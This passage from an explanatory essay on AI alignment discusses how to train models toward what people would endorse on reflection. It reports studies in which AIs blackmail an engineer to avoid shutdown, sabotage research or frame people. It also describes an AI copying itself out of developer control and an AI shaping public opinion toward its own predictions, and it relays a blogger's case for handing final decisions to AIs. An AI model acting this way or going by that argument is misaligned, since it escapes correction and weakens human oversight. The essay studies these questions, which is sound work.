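The carer's lie differs from the training stories only in the listener's memory. A company could fill this gap with stories about people with dementia, patients waking from an anaesthetic and very small children. These stories would distinguish the small-lies rule from the forgiveness rule. In the example of 100 cases, good coverage could remove all five errors on unfamiliar cases.

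Herd wants developers to include in their training data the decisions that would matter most if an AI became powerful. In one of his examples, a user argues convincingly that the AI must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realizes it could influence people to run the world in ways almost everyone would like better. He suggests generating many variations of such cases, including some designed to make the model fail. These cases could make up a small share of the training data, so the extra cost might be low.

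Herd also warns that some of this training could amount to lying to a system that reasons well. If a company trains an AI to seek power in most of its tasks and then trains it to say "I am a helpful assistant who would never seek power", the AI may work out that the statement is false. He expects the training to hold up better when it fits the rest of what the AI has learned and no strong argument contradicts it. He doesn't claim that broader training would solve alignment, and he says there has been little direct research on how much it helps.

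Someone still has to label the new cases, which is difficult when the target is reflective endorsement. Herd advises developers to think carefully about how they want a system to classify borderline forks, but an endorsement predictor is meant to answer questions people haven't thought through. Broader training can also make a novelty detector less useful. Once the company adds a thousand stories about dementia, the detector classifies the subject as familiar and stops sending those cases to people. If labellers gave each story half a minute and judged it badly, the predictor will confidently repeat their mistakes.

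### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

A reason can contain information that a verdict leaves out. The verdict "acceptable" fits both a rule that permits small lies and a rule that permits lies the deceived person would forgive. "Acceptable, because she would forgive him if she found out" supports the second rule over the first. A few hundred verdicts with reasons might therefore show which rule people follow, even if ten thousand without reasons couldn't.

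Anthropic has tested something similar on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which an AI can reach its goal unethically, by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different data and measured how often each copy took the unethical option.

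| Additional training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two kinds of refusal showed the same correct behaviour, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from how the model explained it. The result for advice is more surprising, because that small dataset did as well as one about 28 times larger that resembled the test. In the advice data, a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI has to act.

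Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvements carried over to a broader automated test of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best. Training directly on a test can hide a problem without fixing it. For example, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained that way.

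Claude drafted the answers in the advice data and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. The rewriting was essential, because without it the model still chose the unethical option 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

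In a test that bears directly on endorsement predictors, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with Anthropic's preference model, which predicts what human raters would prefer. This worked even worse than the plain refusals. They believe the preference model judged behaviour poorly in these situations, at a time when nearly all of Anthropic's training for good behaviour used ordinary chats.

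The results are good evidence that explanations can reduce errors on unfamiliar cases. They don't show that explanations reduce the labelling gap, because people today already agree that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer. To test whether explanations reduce that gap, researchers would need cases where a model taught today's reasons could reach verdicts people don't hold today, and a way to check whether those verdicts were correct.

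The reasons people give may also be wrong. For example, a model trained on Fred's made-up reason for killing Steve would learn a principle that Fred doesn't act on. Even when people give their reasons honestly, they may on reflection keep a verdict but reject their original reason for it.

The documents a model is trained on first affect how it generalizes from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical training on examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed, because the documents supplied an assumption that the examples lacked. Developers can use this method to choose between rules that fit the same labels, but they have to know which rule they want.

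OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further training, but the two studies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

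In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the finding that plain refusals helped little, but suggests that Anthropic hadn't found a general solution. Lindsey's team studies models' internal workings, partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Such research might eventually show whether a predictor relies on the size of a lie or on later forgiveness, which would help with unfamiliar cases, but it couldn't show which rule people would endorse on reflection.

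### Drawing judgments out of a model without labels

If labels contain people's mistakes, a developer might try to do without them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested a method that looks for moral judgments a language model has already absorbed from ordinary text. It starts with random labels on a few cases. It then adds and changes labels to make the whole set score better on two measures:

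- how well the model can predict each label from all the others
- how few of the labels contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and also B above A

It keeps a change that improves the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. It uses no human verdicts.

On about 2,000 judgments from the collection used to train Delphi, the method's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested, which was better than asking chatbots directly. Three of the models did slightly better when trained on these labels than when trained on human labels. On a second benchmark, the method raised one small model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday morality, but only from 49% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

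Alizadeh and colleagues also used the human rights statements from the Delphi study. The original models were wrong on about 12% of them, the chatbots on about 10%, and the new method on 4%. Checking for coherence may have removed some prejudice, since denying a right to a few groups is hard to reconcile with granting it to most others. People make similar checks when they reflect, so this result is the best reason to think the method could narrow the labelling gap a little.

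Selecting for coherence can't settle which of two coherent moral views is better. A set of verdicts that always allows kind lies and a set that always condemns them could both be free of contradictions. The method favours whichever set the model finds more predictable, which will probably be the one more common in its training text. Running the method on Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, would be a good test. If the method produced a more consistent version of the moral views of 1930, that would suggest that it mostly recovers the views of the period the model's training text comes from.

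Accuracy scores can't show whether a method predicts what people would endorse on reflection, because they measure agreement with people's current judgments. Suppose a method disagrees with the human label on 19 cases in 100. All 19 answers may be mistakes, or some may be ones that people would reach on reflection, but the score counts them all as errors. Even a method that perfectly predicted reflective judgments would be marked wrong wherever reflection would change people's minds.

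### Keeping people able to revise the target

These methods leave some of the labelling gap in place, so someone has to correct the remaining errors as they come to light. One view is that people should keep that role. The AI follows the best current account of what people want, and people change the account as they learn. This avoids having to predict the outcome of a century of reflection. Nobody in 1940 knew how later generations would define death, but doctors, courts and legislators could change the definition when ventilators arrived.

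This approach also lets people keep reflecting, which is the only direct source of evidence about what they would endorse on reflection. If an AI acts on a wrong prediction, people may discover the mistake as long as they remain free to argue about it, but they won't if the AI's action ends the argument.

Waiting for people lets a harmful practice continue until enough of them recognize it and are willing to stop, and some decisions may come too fast for anyone to consider. The people being waited for may also be a small group. According to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes". Businesses that use Claude come next, followed by individual users. A company that can correct its AI's values is safer than one that can't, but most of the people affected have no say in the corrections.

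A more serious problem is that the AI can influence the people who are supposed to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people will come to accept kind lies, when only 50% accept them now and that share would stay the same without the AI's influence. The AI gives advice based on this prediction, and each year public opinion moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards it. Acceptance reaches 54% after one year, about 63% after five and 68% after ten. The gap between the prediction and public opinion shrinks from 20 points to two, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who checks the prediction against later opinion will conclude that the model foresaw a change that its own advice caused.

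A company could detect its AI's influence on people's opinions by keeping some people away from the AI and comparing their opinions with everyone else's. In a similar experiment before the 2018 US election, researchers randomly chose some Facebook users to lose access to the site, which reduced political polarization and raised reported well-being. But people who avoid an AI still talk to people who use it, so the longer it is in use, the harder it becomes to find anyone it hasn't influenced.

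### Judging outcomes from a person's later standpoint

In *Constructive Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Kanwal and Tran propose building limits on such influence into the AI's goal. They argue that interacting with technology partly shapes people's preferences, so an AI can't treat those preferences as a fixed target. It should instead aim to improve people's lives while meeting certain conditions, one of which is reflective endorsement. The person looks back at a later time on everything that happened, and the AI fails this condition if the person's dissatisfaction exceeds a set limit. This is a narrower test than what the person would conclude after long, well-informed reflection.

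Suppose a son asks an AI whether to keep telling his mother that her dead husband is at work. Today he may want whatever calms her. A year later he may be grateful for the peaceful mornings, or he may wish he had been honest with her while she could still talk about her marriage. An AI that judges by how he would see the choice later tries to give advice he won't regret.

Developers can collect answers for this target, which they can't do for a century of reflection. They can ask a thousand people what they now think of advice they received a year ago and train a model on the replies. The choice of T still matters, since the son may feel differently after one year than after twenty. He may also have been too busy and tired to reflect during that time. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their standard depends on the chosen time and on which parts of the past count as changeable.

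On its own, the condition would reward an AI for persuading people to be satisfied. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare what the person's preferences would be with the AI and what they would be under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor:

> total influence = sum over time of the distance between average preferences with the AI and average preferences under the baseline

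The total must stay within a fixed budget, and the distance must never exceed a set maximum. If an AI raises someone's support for kind lies by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the change lasts ten months, it uses 1.0 of the budget, because the 0.1 is counted once a month.

The formula misses some kinds of influence because it compares averages. An AI that is equally likely to move someone from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1 has a total influence of zero, even though either change would be large. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this. The baseline is harder to fix, because someone has to decide how people ought to develop without the AI. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since it would protect the preferences that most need to change.

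Two of Kanwal and Tran's other conditions would help people correct an AI's mistakes. The AI must not make people more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences. And the less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open. Both conditions seem sensible even without the rest of the framework, but Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch and haven't tested it on a real system.

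### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the opposing view, that people should eventually give the final say on most important decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values as a result. The blogger expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. He is as worried as anyone about locking in 21st-century moral views, and thinks human control could do this too.

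His strongest argument is that people may reject good moral advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If an AI showed that humanity was neglecting the suffering of wild animals or conscious computer programs, he expects that most people would ignore it. People have already made the moral changes they found easy, so the remaining errors are likely to be the ones they most resist correcting. A human veto would then block the most valuable advice, even if the AI predicted reflective verdicts perfectly.

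He compares the veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose 90% of an AI's proposals are right, each right one does 1 unit of good, and each wrong one does L units of harm. Suppose also that people veto 20% of the right proposals and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Average result per proposal | If L = 1 | If L = 10 |
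|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0.9 − 0.1L | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Human veto | 0.72 − 0.05L | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The veto is worth having when a wrong proposal does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the AI were right 99% of the time, this threshold would rise to about 40. So the case for letting the AI decide gets stronger as AIs improve, and the case for a veto is strongest for decisions that nobody can undo. But nobody has the reflective verdicts needed to check the AI's success rate, whereas in chess anyone can see who won.

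Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over power to AIs yet. He would first want strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals. They should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, avoid locking in their current values, and have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible through a legal process. Governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, to prevent one company from imposing its own values.

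Some of these tests rely on present judgment. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers might mark an AI down for a conclusion they would accept after another fifty years of thought. Checking whether different companies' AIs agree would protect against a company that rigs its own model. It would protect less against errors that all the models learned from similar data, and in the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, different models tended to make the same choices.

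Handing over to AIs may not avoid the need to predict human reflection either. If there are objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find and follow them, whether or not people would endorse the result. If there aren't, he wants the AIs to compromise between the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of people would end up believing that total welfare is what matters, so the AIs would give that theory half the votes in an imaginary parliament. The AIs would have to estimate that 50% themselves, since the labels don't contain it.

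One reply is that AIs' own reflection may be about as good a guide as anyone's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) says that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be a close call, but that Claude would probably win. He is still very worried about the alignment of future models. The comparison is also with a single typical person, and a society can correct some of its members' mistakes.

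Bentham's Bulldog responds to the fear of alien values by pointing out that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless someone locks them in. He would rather they changed through careful thought than through competition between whichever values spread fastest. His argument is a good reason not to expect the future to share our views, but people may care how their values change as well as what they become. Someone might accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them after a lifetime of argument, yet object to an AI reaching the same conclusion and acting on it before anyone else has been persuaded.

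He also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth, so each side might get most of what it wants. This would limit how much a wrong prediction could harm human life, but almost everything in the universe would depend on the AIs' values, and people might be unable to take back distant regions once the AIs had settled them.

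Both views allow for a period in which people make the decisions and AIs advise them. During that time, an AI will sometimes recommend something most people find repugnant. It may have found a moral error that people resist correcting, or it may have extended their values badly. The natural test is to ask for its reasons and see whether people come to agree. This works only if it is harder for the AI to persuade people of a bad conclusion than of a good one.
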